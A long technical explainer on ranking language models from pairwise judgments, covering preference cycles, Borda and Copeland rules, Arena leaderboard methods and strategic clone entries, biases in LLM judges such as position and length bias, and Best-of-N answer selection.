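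Two further comparisons look more favourable to Best-of-Nash. On HelpSteer2 prompts, with 128 answers to choose from, its win rate was 68.0%, against 64.0% for choosing the answer that a Bradley–Terry reward model scored highest. The researchers built the reward model and the pairwise judge from the same language model and training pairs, which makes the comparison fairer. But they didn't include Borda selection, so the four-point gain could come entirely from judging answers in pairs rather than from the equilibrium. In the other test, Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% with a much smaller language model, while training that model towards an equilibrium reached only 41.5%. The training made only one pass over the data, and more training might have narrowed the gap.

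### How often real preferences cycle

The equilibrium always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists, so its practical value depends on how often there isn't one. Theory suggests this could be common. When Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of raters among the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. They also proved that, with a fixed number of raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches 0. The proof assumes that raters rank answers partly at random and that no answer is more than a fixed number of times as appealing as another, so every large set contains many serious contenders. A set with one excellent answer and many poor ones would behave differently.

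Condorcet winners are more common in simulations where preferences are less random. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a simulation in which 15 voters prefer candidates whose positions are close to their own. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three candidates and 59% of the time with fifty. The paper also cites a review of 37 studies of real votes, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon".

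The 73.8% that Hosseini and colleagues report is not directly comparable with these figures. It counts only samples in which the Condorcet winner also had the highest Borda score, so the share of samples with a Condorcet winner could be larger. It is also based on a preference model's predictions, which may be more or less consistent than people's choices.

Comparisons between whole models seem to cycle less. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 beat every other model that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) selected, even though the votes violated stronger transitivity conditions. *Game Arena* (2026) found no cycles among eight models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of deception and persuasion. Random samples of 1,000 of these games contained an average of 2.05 cycles, while samples as large as the full dataset averaged 0.047. Most of the cycles in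 the small samples were therefore noise, so a study with few comparisons per pair will overcount cycles.

Cycles are easier to find when the "voters" are conflicting criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length as voters on which language model was better, and found widespread cycles when both accuracy and efficiency were included. Its criterion was easy to meet, since a subject counted as cyclic if any three of the six measures produced a cycle among any three models.

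A single language model's choices can cycle for a similar reason. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes some cycles to a model switching between several consistent rankings when someone repeats the question, so averaging its choices is like counting the votes of people who disagree. Cycles can also come from errors. When *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers, the rate of three-way cycles ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

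Tests on artificial data can't show how common cycles are. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) created its cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, for example by judging one pair on helpfulness and the next on honesty. The resulting data can test whether a preference model can learn a cycle, but the researchers decided in advance how many cycles it would contain.

The right way to handle a cycle depends on its cause. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles mainly as signs of unreliable judgments and filters out the suspect comparisons, while acknowledging that this can remove valid preferences when the disagreement is real. An equilibrium mixture treats the cycle as genuine. More comparisons can help show whether it is. If Z really beats X 60% of the time, about 100 independent comparisons of the two should put the result two standard errors above one half. A cycle caused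 by noise will usually disappear as comparisons accumulate, though a consistent bias in the judge could preserve it.

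## How the set of opponents changes a score

If A and B are the only candidates, A wins, because the judge prefers it 55% of the time. Adding D leaves A's Borda score at 0.55, since A also beats D 55% of the time. B's score rises from 0.45 to 0.675, the average of 0.45 against A and 0.90 against D. B now ranks first, even though the judge still prefers A to B 55% of the time.

The Borda rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition in Arrow's theorem that the order of two options may depend only on preferences between those two. It does so because adding candidate j changes i's lead over k, counted in total wins, by p(i,j) − p(k,j). A starts with a lead of 0.10 over B. Adding D changes that lead by 0.55 − 0.90, or −0.35, and adding C would change it by −0.25, so either is enough to put B ahead.

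Under strong stochastic transitivity, adding a candidate can't reverse the order of two others, because ranking by average win probability (the Borda order) always matches the head-to-head order. The averages themselves still change. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and two candidates have strengths of 4 and 2, so the second wins a third of the time. If a third candidate with strength 1 joins, the second candidate's average win probability rises to 0.50, although it hasn't improved. The ratio of the first two candidates' fitted strengths stays at 2 to 1.

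Fitting strengths has this advantage only when the model is true. A fit to A and B alone puts A ahead by 0.20, but B led by 0.36 in the earlier balanced fit that included D.

### Clones

A clone of candidate i is a candidate that has the same win probability as i against every other opponent and ties with i. Adding a clone provides no new information about the other candidates, but it can change their scores.

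Each extra copy of Z entered in the X, Y, Z cycle adds 0.40 to X's total wins, 0.60 to Y's and 0.50 to Z's.

| Candidate | Borda, one Z | Borda, two Zs | Borda, four Zs | Borda, five Zs | Equilibrium mixture, any number of Zs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.650 | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.483 | 1/6 |
| Y | 0.350 | 0.433 | 0.500 | 0.517 | 1/6 |
| Z | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2/3 in total |

Adding four more copies of Z moves Y from last place to first. Collecting more votes wouldn't prevent this, and neither would fitting a Bradley–Terry model, since in a round robin it ranks the options in the same order as their Borda scores.

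Adding copies of Z doesn't distort the equilibrium mixture, because the copies share the probability that a single Z would get. A Condorcet winner still wins when its rivals are copied, since it beats the copies too. If the winner itself is copied, the two versions tie with each other and beat everyone else. Copies can, however, change a ranking based on Copeland scores. In the cycle, all three candidates start with one win each, but adding a second Z gives Y two wins and leaves the others with one.

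### How Arena turns votes into ranks

The set of opponents matters a great deal on public leaderboards, where companies choose which models to enter. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard. Arena usually picks public models with equal probability but gives extra battles to new and leading ones. An earlier policy from LMArena favoured models with high or uncertain scores.

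Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, weighting them to correct for the uneven schedule. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, describes a version in which each vote's weight is one divided by the probability of picking that pair. Arena says that weighting the votes keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. This is roughly right for a fixed set of models, except for pairs that it never compares, such as a new model and one that Arena had already retired.

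The weights also don't stop scores from depending on which models are in the set, and the set changes quickly. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the text leaderboard gained 13 entries in September 2026, three of them different sizes of the same model, Granite 4.2. In July, Arena added Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Entries like these are probably much more alike than two models from different companies, though they aren't exact clones.

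Users may prefer an answer partly for its style, so Arena also publishes style-controlled rankings. The ranking code that LMArena released adds features of the battle to the Bradley–Terry formula. With one feature, the formula becomes

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + β × (style difference)

and the fit estimates β along with the strengths. Suppose i beats j 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.405, but i's answers are always longer and the fit attributes 0.30 of that to length. The remaining lead of 0.105 corresponds to a win probability of about 53%. Whether this is an improvement depends on why people prefer longer answers. If the extra text is useful, the adjustment removes part of what makes the model better.

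Arena corrects for other biases in the same way. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a feature to the fit for each bias.

Each score comes with a confidence interval. In November 2025, Arena stopped allowing ties in its main ranking, which now follows the scores alone, and began showing a "rank spread" beside each rank. As Arena defines it, for model M

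best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above M's

worst rank = 1 + number of models whose upper limit lies above M's lower limit

The second count leaves out M itself. Suppose three models have scores of 1500, 1494 and 1488, each with an interval of 5 points either way. The first model's spread is 1 to 2, the second's is 1 to 3 and the third's is 2 to 3. Arena treats models as tied when their spreads overlap, so the first and third models tie at rank 2, even though their intervals, 1495 to 1505 and 1483 to 1493, don't overlap.

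### Extra entries as lottery tickets

Clones can also help a company when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true and all voters have the same preferences. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. Every entry gets its own random draw of votes, so a company that submits the same model twice can benefit from the luckier draw. This advantage would vanish with unlimited votes, unlike the effect of the copies of Z.

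The scores at the top of Arena are close enough for luck to affect the ranking. Hays and colleagues report that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which is a lead of about 56 Elo points, or an average of 3 points per place. A model with 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points. The higher-scoring of two equally strong entries with that many votes therefore scores about 6 points too high on average, enough to move up two places. With 10,000 votes each, the excess falls to about 2 points.

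For the same reason, a few votes can decide a rank. With 10,000 votes per model, models one place apart differ by only about 43 wins on average. Deleting slightly more than that many of the higher model's wins over the lower one would swap a pair with this average gap, and closer pairs would need fewer deletions.

In the theoretical analysis, companies want to come first on particular leaderboards, such as the overall one or the one for models with downloadable weights. Entering a copy of a model gives the company another chance to win, but it also changes the competition that every model faces, which can help or hurt. The researchers proved that the effect of this change in competition shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes per pair. With enough models and votes, an extra copy of any model with a real chance of coming first therefore improves the company's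 chance of winning, unless the company is already almost certain to win. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or about 53%.

They also simulated votes, using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. Some models rose seven or more places after the company added one copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, and the models that gained most had many close rivals. The simulation leaves out disagreement between voters, so it isolates the effect of luck.

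Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models in advance. The platform fits the scores as usual, then lowers each model's score to the lowest score among that model and the models its company ranked above it. Suppose two copies of a model score 1495 and 1510. If the company ranked the 1495 copy first, both end up at 1495, and if it ranked the other copy first, the scores don't change. The company's best score is the score of the copy it ranked first, so submitting a second copy doesn't give it another chance at a higher score.

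The researchers proved that, with enough models and votes, a company can gain very little from any strategy other than submitting each distinct model once. When companies rank their models correctly, the correction also never increases the largest error in the scores. But a company may not know which of its models is better, or may have a reason to lie. For example, its closed model might be slightly better than its open one. If the company reports this, an unlucky score for the closed model would lower the open model's score and might keep it from topping the open-model leaderboard. One variant of the correction applies the company's ranking only when the models' confidence intervals overlap, and another applies it separately within each leaderboard.

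### Private tests and public scores

Hays and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of models to Arena, and one copy ranked several places above another. The copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so a reader who checked the intervals would have treated them as tied.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, in which a company tries several unreleased versions on the platform and publishes only the best. If ten equally good versions get 1,000 votes each, the best score will be about 17 points too high on average, or nearly six places at the spacing above. They also objected that companies with closed models got more of the platform's data than developers of open ones, and that the platform retired many models without telling their developers.

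LMArena defends private testing by arguing that AI companies already compare many versions internally, and that testing them on the platform lets the public influence which ones the companies choose. This is a reasonable argument for letting users try unreleased models, but it doesn't justify publishing a score that a company selected for being high. Arena's current policy addresses that selection more directly by marking the score of a previously tested model as preliminary until the public version has enough new votes. Hays and colleagues agree that a lucky private test gives no advantage if the public score uses only fresh votes.

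Fresh votes don't remove every advantage of testing. A company that tries ten different versions can choose one that Arena's voters really prefer. It can also use conversation data from the tests for further training. In April 2025, Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena now requires companies that show a model early to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

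Arena still allows companies to test several versions and still retires models, for example when a newer version replaces them. It now lists retired models publicly, so readers can see that the opponents have changed. But the remaining models' scores can still shift when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold.

### How far ranking rules agree

In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) applied 72 ranking rules to the same results for 20 language models. Each model attempted each of 120 questions 80 times, with 30 questions drawn from each of four mathematics competitions. They compared each rule's ranking with the ranking by average accuracy, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

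The average tau was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the competition. With 20 models, that means about 6 of the 190 pairs were in a different order. Between 19 and 34 rules matched the accuracy order exactly. The lowest tau in each competition was between 0.68 and 0.79. The largest disagreements came from a few voting rules and from methods that gave harder questions more weight.

This agreement says less about human votes than it seems to, because the comparisons came from right and wrong answers. One model beats another on an attempt if it is right and the other is wrong, and otherwise they tie. If a tie counts as half a win, then

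p(i,j) = 1/2 + (accuracy of i − accuracy of j)/2

These win probabilities can't form a cycle, and a more accurate model does better against every opponent, so the Borda order matches the accuracy order whichever other models are included. Human preferences don't guarantee either property, so the Borda order of two models may depend on which others are included.

Noise caused more disagreement than the choice of rule. When the researchers used only one attempt per question, even the best rules had an average tau between 0.78 and 0.86 with the full accuracy ranking. Repeating this test on random groups of 5, 10 and 15 models hardly changed the average, but the results varied much more between small groups than between large ones. For one competition, the standard deviation was 0.209 for groups of 5 and 0.057 for groups of 15.

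Even when different rules agree, they can also all miss information that was lost when the comparisons were pooled. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In another, every user's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same pairwise win rates, so any rule that uses only those rates puts a, b and c in the top three for both, even though 40% of users in the first population like those three least.

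Haghtalab and colleagues propose that, for every k, no more than about 1/k of users should prefer some excluded model to all of the top k. The first population violates this at k = 3, since 40% prefer f to all of the top three. Their method keeps the share within a constant multiple of 1/k, but it needs roughly k comparisons from each user, ignoring logarithmic factors. A leaderboard where most people vote once or twice would need many more comparisons from each person.

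### Fixed opponents, weights and rank sets

Comparing every model with the same fixed opponents, called anchors, can stop other entrants from changing a model's score. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) does this for translation between Japanese and English. It uses 20 anchor models with win rates spread from about 2% to 96%. Each new model translates 70 texts, and a language model compares each translation with every anchor's version. This takes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7, however many models have already been tested.

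The researchers combine these results with stored comparisons between the anchors and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model for each new AI model. Other new models can't affect the score because their results aren't included in the fit. The researchers then convert the fitted strength to a score from 0 to 10.

Anchors keep the opponents constant, but the choice of anchors can still change the ranking. If C and D are the anchors, B averages 0.85 and A averages 0.55, so B ranks first, even though the judge would usually prefer A to B if it compared them directly. Anchors also become less useful as models improve. On translation into Japanese, two newer Gemini models both scored 9.99 out of 10, which leaves almost no room to separate them. Replacing the anchors would restore that room, but Lin and Lensenmayer warn that scores from a new set aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The scores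 also depend on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is itself one of the anchors.

Another option is to keep an open pool but give each group of clones the weight of a single opponent. With five Zs in the cycle, each would count as one fifth of an opponent, and X's Borda score would return to 0.65. Hays and colleagues cite 2025 work by Procaccia and colleagues on how clones can distort Bradley–Terry rankings when voters disagree. Reweighting opponents addresses this kind of distortion, but five copies would still have five chances to score well by luck.

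Weighting also requires someone to decide which models are clones. A platform often can't inspect a closed model, and Hays and colleagues note that a company could make small changes to avoid detection. A looser definition would catch more disguised copies, but it would also reduce the weight of models that are similar for legitimate reasons.

Rank sets account for noise by giving each model a range of possible ranks. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) constructs them from average win rates, using a small set of human comparisons to correct errors in a much larger set made by a language-model judge. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

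With enough data, the method guarantees that all the ranges contain the true ranks at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Arena's rank spread uses a separate interval for each model, so 95% intervals don't guarantee this for the whole table. The stronger guarantee requires wider ranges. With 12 models, two win rates must differ by about 4.6 standard errors before the method separates them, compared with about 2 for a single pair chosen in advance.

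In tests on 12 models from Chatbot Arena, the corrected rank sets were more likely to contain the ranking based on human preferences than sets based only on a language model's verdicts. But even the true ranks depend on which opponents are in the pool. With enough votes, B's rank set would contain only first place in a pool of A, B and D. If D were removed, A's rank set would contain only first place instead.

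## Errors in the judge's probabilities

A good choice of opponents doesn't help if the judge's win probabilities are wrong. Language-model judges make several kinds of error, and a ranking rule that is robust to one kind can be very sensitive to another.

### Order bias

Many language models favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. A's true log-odds against B are ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Putting A first raises them to 0.60, which gives A a win probability of 0.65. Putting B first lowers them to −0.20, which gives A a win probability of 0.45. If B always comes first, A appears to lose to B and is no longer the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score falls only from 0.55 to 0.52.

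The size of the bias varies a lot between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated it for three models that compared summaries: −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A negative number means a preference for the second answer. As a shift in log-odds, −2.35 would make a judge pick the second of two equally good answers 91% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that order bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. A constant shift in log-odds would produce this pattern, since a shift of 0.4 moves a probability of 0.50 by 0.10 but a probability of 0.90 by only 0.03 up or 0.04 down.

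The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. There are several ways to combine the two results, and the table shows each one applied to the judge with a bias of 0.4.

| Pair | True | First answer leads the prompt | Second answer leads the prompt | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Only verdicts that survive the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
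| A against B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.548 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B against C | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.792 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| B against D | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.894 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders works well when the bias is small, but it pulls every result towards one half. With a bias of 2.35 in log-odds, a true 0.90 becomes 0.73 and a true 0.55 becomes 0.52. Both stay above one half, so the better output still wins each pair. Averaging the log-odds removes a constant bias exactly, but it requires a probability for each order. It doesn't work with bare verdicts, which amount to probabilities of 0 or 1 and so have infinite log-odds.

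*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict only if it stays the same when the two outputs switch places, and recording a tie otherwise. If the judge draws its verdicts at random according to its probabilities, and each tie counts as half a win, the expected result equals the average of the two probabilities. If the analyst drops the ties instead, A's odds of winning the remaining comparisons are the product of its odds in the two orders, so the position bias cancels but the true log-odds double. A's win probability of 0.55 becomes 0.60, and the analyst discards about half of the comparisons between A and B.

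Many judges always return the likelier verdict instead of drawing one at random. With such a judge, a bias of 0.4 turns every true probability between about 0.40 and 0.60 into a tie. A ties with all three rivals, while B still beats C and D, so B now comes first by Copeland score as well as Borda score.

An analyst can also estimate the bias along with the strengths. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each judge k its own bias b_k:

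log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = s_i − s_j + b_k if i comes first, or s_i − s_j − b_k if j comes first

They prefer fitting a bias term to averaging probabilities across the two orders because the averages generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, even when the judge's underlying preferences do. They collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 language models, with each pair shown in both orders. For five order-sensitive judges, they then kept mostly the judgments from one order. A fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while the fit with a bias term stayed stable.

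The bias can be estimated even if each pair appears in only one order, as long as the orders form a loop: X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X. The strengths cancel around the loop and leave three times the bias. But a real cycle can produce the same probabilities. With comparisons in only those orders, a bias of 1.0 and a consistent ranking of X, Z, Y fit the X, Y, Z matrix perfectly. Only comparisons in the opposite order can show which explanation is right.

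### Hard verdicts, soft verdicts and confidence

A hard verdict records only which answer won, while a soft verdict keeps the probability. Rounding every entry in the four-answer matrix to 0 or 1 turns the Borda ranking into the Copeland ranking, so the winner changes from B to A.

An overconfident judge pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, as rounding does, but less far. Suppose it multiplies all log-odds by k. As k increases, B's wins over C and D have little room to grow because they are already large, while A's narrow wins keep growing. When k passes about 5.5, A's 0.55 becomes 0.75 and A overtakes B. *Preference learning made easy* simulated opinionated judges with k = 5, which in this example would shrink B's lead to 0.756 against 0.732. Underconfidence can cause the opposite mistake. If the true probabilities were the ones at k = 6, A would have the highest Borda score, but a judge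 that divided the log-odds by 6 would produce the original matrix and put B first.

Multiplying all the log-odds by the same positive constant never moves a probability across one half, so it can't change a Copeland score. It also can't change the Borda order if the matrix of win probabilities satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because the rescaled matrix satisfies it too.

Copeland scores lose this protection when the candidates are whole models and the confidence error affects each prompt's probability before the probabilities are averaged. Suppose the judge gives model i a win probability of 0.55 on 60% of prompts and 0.10 on the rest. The average is 0.37, so i loses. If the judge instead reports only the winner on each prompt, i wins on 60% of prompts and therefore wins the comparison.

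### Using more than the top verdict

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether taking the mean of a judge's output distribution is more accurate than taking its most likely output. Across four language models and two datasets of human-checked preferences, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which included both grading and comparing answers. When the judges wrote out their reasoning before picking the better of two answers, using the mean raised accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 68.9% to 74.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 88.4% to 88.6% for GPT-4o.

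For these two-way choices, the gain comes from combining the probabilities from the two orders before picking a verdict. This also mattered in a further test that let Llama-3.1-8B declare a tie. Taking the top verdict in each order and then combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, with a tie counting as half right. Pooling the two distributions and then taking the top verdict gave 73.1%.

The two procedures differ only on pairs where the verdict changes with the order, so those pairs still carry information. With a bias of 0.4, A against B is one such pair, because its probabilities of 0.65 and 0.45 produce opposite verdicts, but their average correctly favours A. However, forcing a winner on these pairs makes the judge overconfident, and the mean squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the pooled probability gave the same accuracy with an error of 0.222.

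Written reasoning can remove much of this information, because the judge tends to commit to a verdict while reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise distribution was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Its accuracy was also higher without reasoning, at 90.5%. But smaller judges often couldn't compare answers without reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on the other dataset fell from 75.4% with reasoning to 33.4% without it, which is worse than guessing.

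*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found cases where hard verdicts work better than soft ones. Eight small open-weight models compared every pair of 16 summaries for each of 100 articles. The researchers averaged the results over the two presentation orders, then fitted Bradley–Terry scores. In a complete round robin, fitting to hard verdicts ranks candidates by Copeland score and fitting to soft verdicts ranks them by Borda score, so the study also compares those two rules. For six of the eight judges, hard verdicts agreed better with human ratings. When the researchers pooled all eight judges, soft verdicts did better, with a rank correlation of 0.494 against 0.473. A single weak judge's probabilities may be too noisy for their sizes to help, but pooling averages out some of the noise.

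### Telling noise from a real cycle

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) measured how often a judge's preferences among three models' answers to the same instruction formed a cycle. For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was 4% when the three models differed clearly in strength and 8% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% regardless of the differences in strength. Picking each winner by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than guessing. Both judges are old models, so these rates may not be typical of current ones.

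A judge with a perfectly consistent ranking can still produce cycles through random mistakes. If each verdict is independently wrong with probability ε, the chance of a cycle among three candidates is

(1 − ε)² × ε + (1 − ε) × ε² = ε × (1 − ε)

The first term covers the case where the judge errs only when comparing the best candidate with the worst, and the second covers the case where it errs on both of the other pairs. Error rates of about 4% and 9% would therefore be enough to explain GPT-4-Turbo's figures.

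Repeated queries can test whether random noise explains the cycles. With ε = 0.1, single verdicts form cycles 9% of the time. The majority of five independent verdicts is wrong less than 1% of the time, so using majorities should also reduce the cycle rate to below 1%. If the rate stays near 9%, random noise isn't the cause.

The repeats need to be independent, and they may not be if the same question is simply asked again. In *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, Li (2025) had ChatGPT compare 100 short poems in both orders, with its randomness set close to zero. In each of three runs, 39% of pairs got inconsistent verdicts when the order changed. Repeating such a query mostly reproduces the same mistake, so it's better to vary the order and wording as well. Three changes of wording or language raised Li's estimate of ChatGPT's error rate by 46% on average,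 but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 2.5%.

Li's method also estimates error rates without knowing the right answers, by comparing the spread of the candidates' scores with the spread that a given error rate would produce. For ChatGPT on the poems, the estimate was 13%. But if every verdict had a 13% chance of error, about 23% of pairs would be inconsistent, and the observed figure was 39%. The assumption that all pairs have the same error rate is probably wrong, since close pairs should be harder to judge than clear ones.

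Order bias causes only some cycles. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced a cycle even when all three verdicts stayed the same after the outputs were swapped. Averaging both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced its cycles by 17% to 44% but didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo. Changing the prompt helped less. Adding a checklist helped slightly, asking for written reasoning reduced order bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the improvement from new prompts as limited.

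Analysts should correct order bias before counting cycles. Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for one criterion on a dataset with six candidates per conversation. If every pair has one winner, at most 8 of the 20 triples can be cycles, a rate of 0.40. A rate of 0.44 is possible only if the count used uncorrected probabilities, where each answer in a pair can win when it is shown first.

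Averaging over many instructions removes most cycles. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the average win rates among 20 models, although the win rates didn't fit a single scale exactly. When they ranked the models by win rate against one baseline, on average only 61% of models kept their position after the baseline changed.

### Several judges of unequal reliability

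Averaging several judges' probabilities gives each judge the same influence. Qian and colleagues instead let the data decide how much each judge counts. Their model, BT-σ, gives judge k a number t_k (written σ_k in the paper) and assumes that

p_k(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/t_k))

All the judges share one set of strengths, but a judge with a large t_k distinguishes them less sharply. If i leads j by 2, a judge with t = 1 prefers i 88% of the time and a judge with t = 4 prefers it 62% of the time. At the best fit, the gaps between observed and predicted probabilities satisfy

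sum over judges k and opponents j of (p_k(i,j) − predicted p_k(i,j)) / t_k = 0

so a gap from the judge with t = 4 counts a quarter as much as the same gap from the judge with t = 1. The fit needs no human labels.

On the summaries, BT-σ raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505. On a set of chatbot replies, the average correlation rose from 0.585 to 0.598, and applying the same weighting to hard verdicts gave 0.602. These gains are small, and the reported significance tests compare the new methods with plain averaging rather than with the unweighted Bradley–Terry fit.

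Plain averaging reached only 0.452 on the summaries. It may have used uncorrected probabilities, since Qian and colleagues describe the swap correction as a step for the Bradley–Terry methods. The lack of a Bradley–Terry fit can't explain the poor result, because both methods give the same order when they use the same probabilities from a complete round robin.

The learned weights, 1/t_k, correlated at 0.72 with the judges' accuracy and 0.90 with their freedom from cycles, though these figures are rough because there were only eight judges. The weights also reflect confidence. If two judges have the same preferences but one's log-odds are five times as large, that judge gets five times the weight, although its ranking is no better. The method also needs token probabilities, which Qian and colleagues say restricts it to open-weight models.

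### Choosing the next comparison

When comparisons are expensive, an analyst can spend them on the pairs whose order is most in doubt. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, approximate the uncertainty in the fitted scores with a bell curve. If i is ahead of j, the probability that their true order is the reverse is

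Φ(−(s_i − s_j) / standard error of the difference)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 0.36 with a standard error of 0.4 gives an 18% chance of reversal. A lead of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.6 gives less than 1%, so the first pair should be compared next even though its standard error is smaller.

With 16 summaries, there are 240 possible comparisons, counting both orders. With Flan-T5 as the judge, an older rule that minimises overall uncertainty needed about 83 comparisons to reach 90% of the correlation with human coherence ratings that the full set achieves. The reversal rule needed 28. Across the tests, the new rules needed roughly 50% to 60% fewer comparisons than the older one. Correcting order bias reduced the reversal rule's 28 comparisons to 20, but each corrected comparison takes two calls to the judge.

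The uncertainty estimates are less useful for deciding whether to trust a finished ranking. Fathullah and Gales used them to separate rankings that agreed well with people from rankings that agreed badly. The area under the ROC curve was mostly between 61% and 66%, where 50% is chance. They attributed this partly to overconfident judges, but rescaling the probabilities with a single temperature didn't solve the problem.

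### Errors that all the judges share

Suppose every judge adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the longer answer, and B is longer than A. A's win probability against B falls from 0.55 to 0.475, whichever answer is shown first. Swapping their order can't reveal this error, and adding judges or repeats only gives a more precise estimate of 0.475. Every ranking rule receives a matrix in which B beats A.

A judge with this kind of error can even do well on consistency tests. If it always picks the longer answer, its verdict never changes when the two answers switch places and its preferences never form a cycle, so BT-σ could give it a large weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority without outside evidence.

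If the analyst suspects that length biases the judge, adding a length term to the fit can help. In Xu and colleagues' round robin of 20 models, this correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 85.4% to 96.4%. Switching to the round robin from comparisons with a single baseline model had raised it only from 81.4% to 85.4%. But they used Arena's style-controlled ranking as the reference, so the comparison favours the length correction.

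A small set of human comparisons can reveal biases that nobody thought to model. Cai and colleagues start from the judges' shared ranking and adjust it to fit the human votes. Fitting human votes alone requires estimating 19 numbers for 20 models, whereas rescaling the judges' shared scores requires only one. If those scores are right apart from their scale, rescaling makes the expected error due to limited human data about one nineteenth as large. If they are wrong in other ways, rescaling leaves an error that more human votes can't remove. Cai and colleagues therefore choose how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well the fit at each weight would predict a human vote left out of it. Human votes still can't correct the judges' preference for longer outputs if the voters share it.

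## Choosing one answer from many samples

A language model that gets a problem wrong on one attempt often gets it right on another. Best-of-N uses this by drawing N answers and choosing one. The choice is easy when something outside the model, such as a hidden test suite for a program, can check the answers. Without such a check, a judge has to pick the best answer, and the judge is often the same model that wrote the answers.

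If the answers are short, the simplest rule is to return the most common one. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works for maths problems with a single numerical answer but not for more general tasks. Two correct programs, for instance, are rarely identical.

A selection rule can return a right answer only if the pool contains one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) defines oracle accuracy as the share of problems with at least one right answer among the N samples, which is the accuracy of a perfect selector. A selector can therefore gain at most the difference between oracle accuracy and the accuracy of a single sample. Oracle accuracy can be very high. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled all the attempts on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks for agents working at a command line, and found a successful attempt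 for 98.9% of the tasks.

### Schedules for 64 answers

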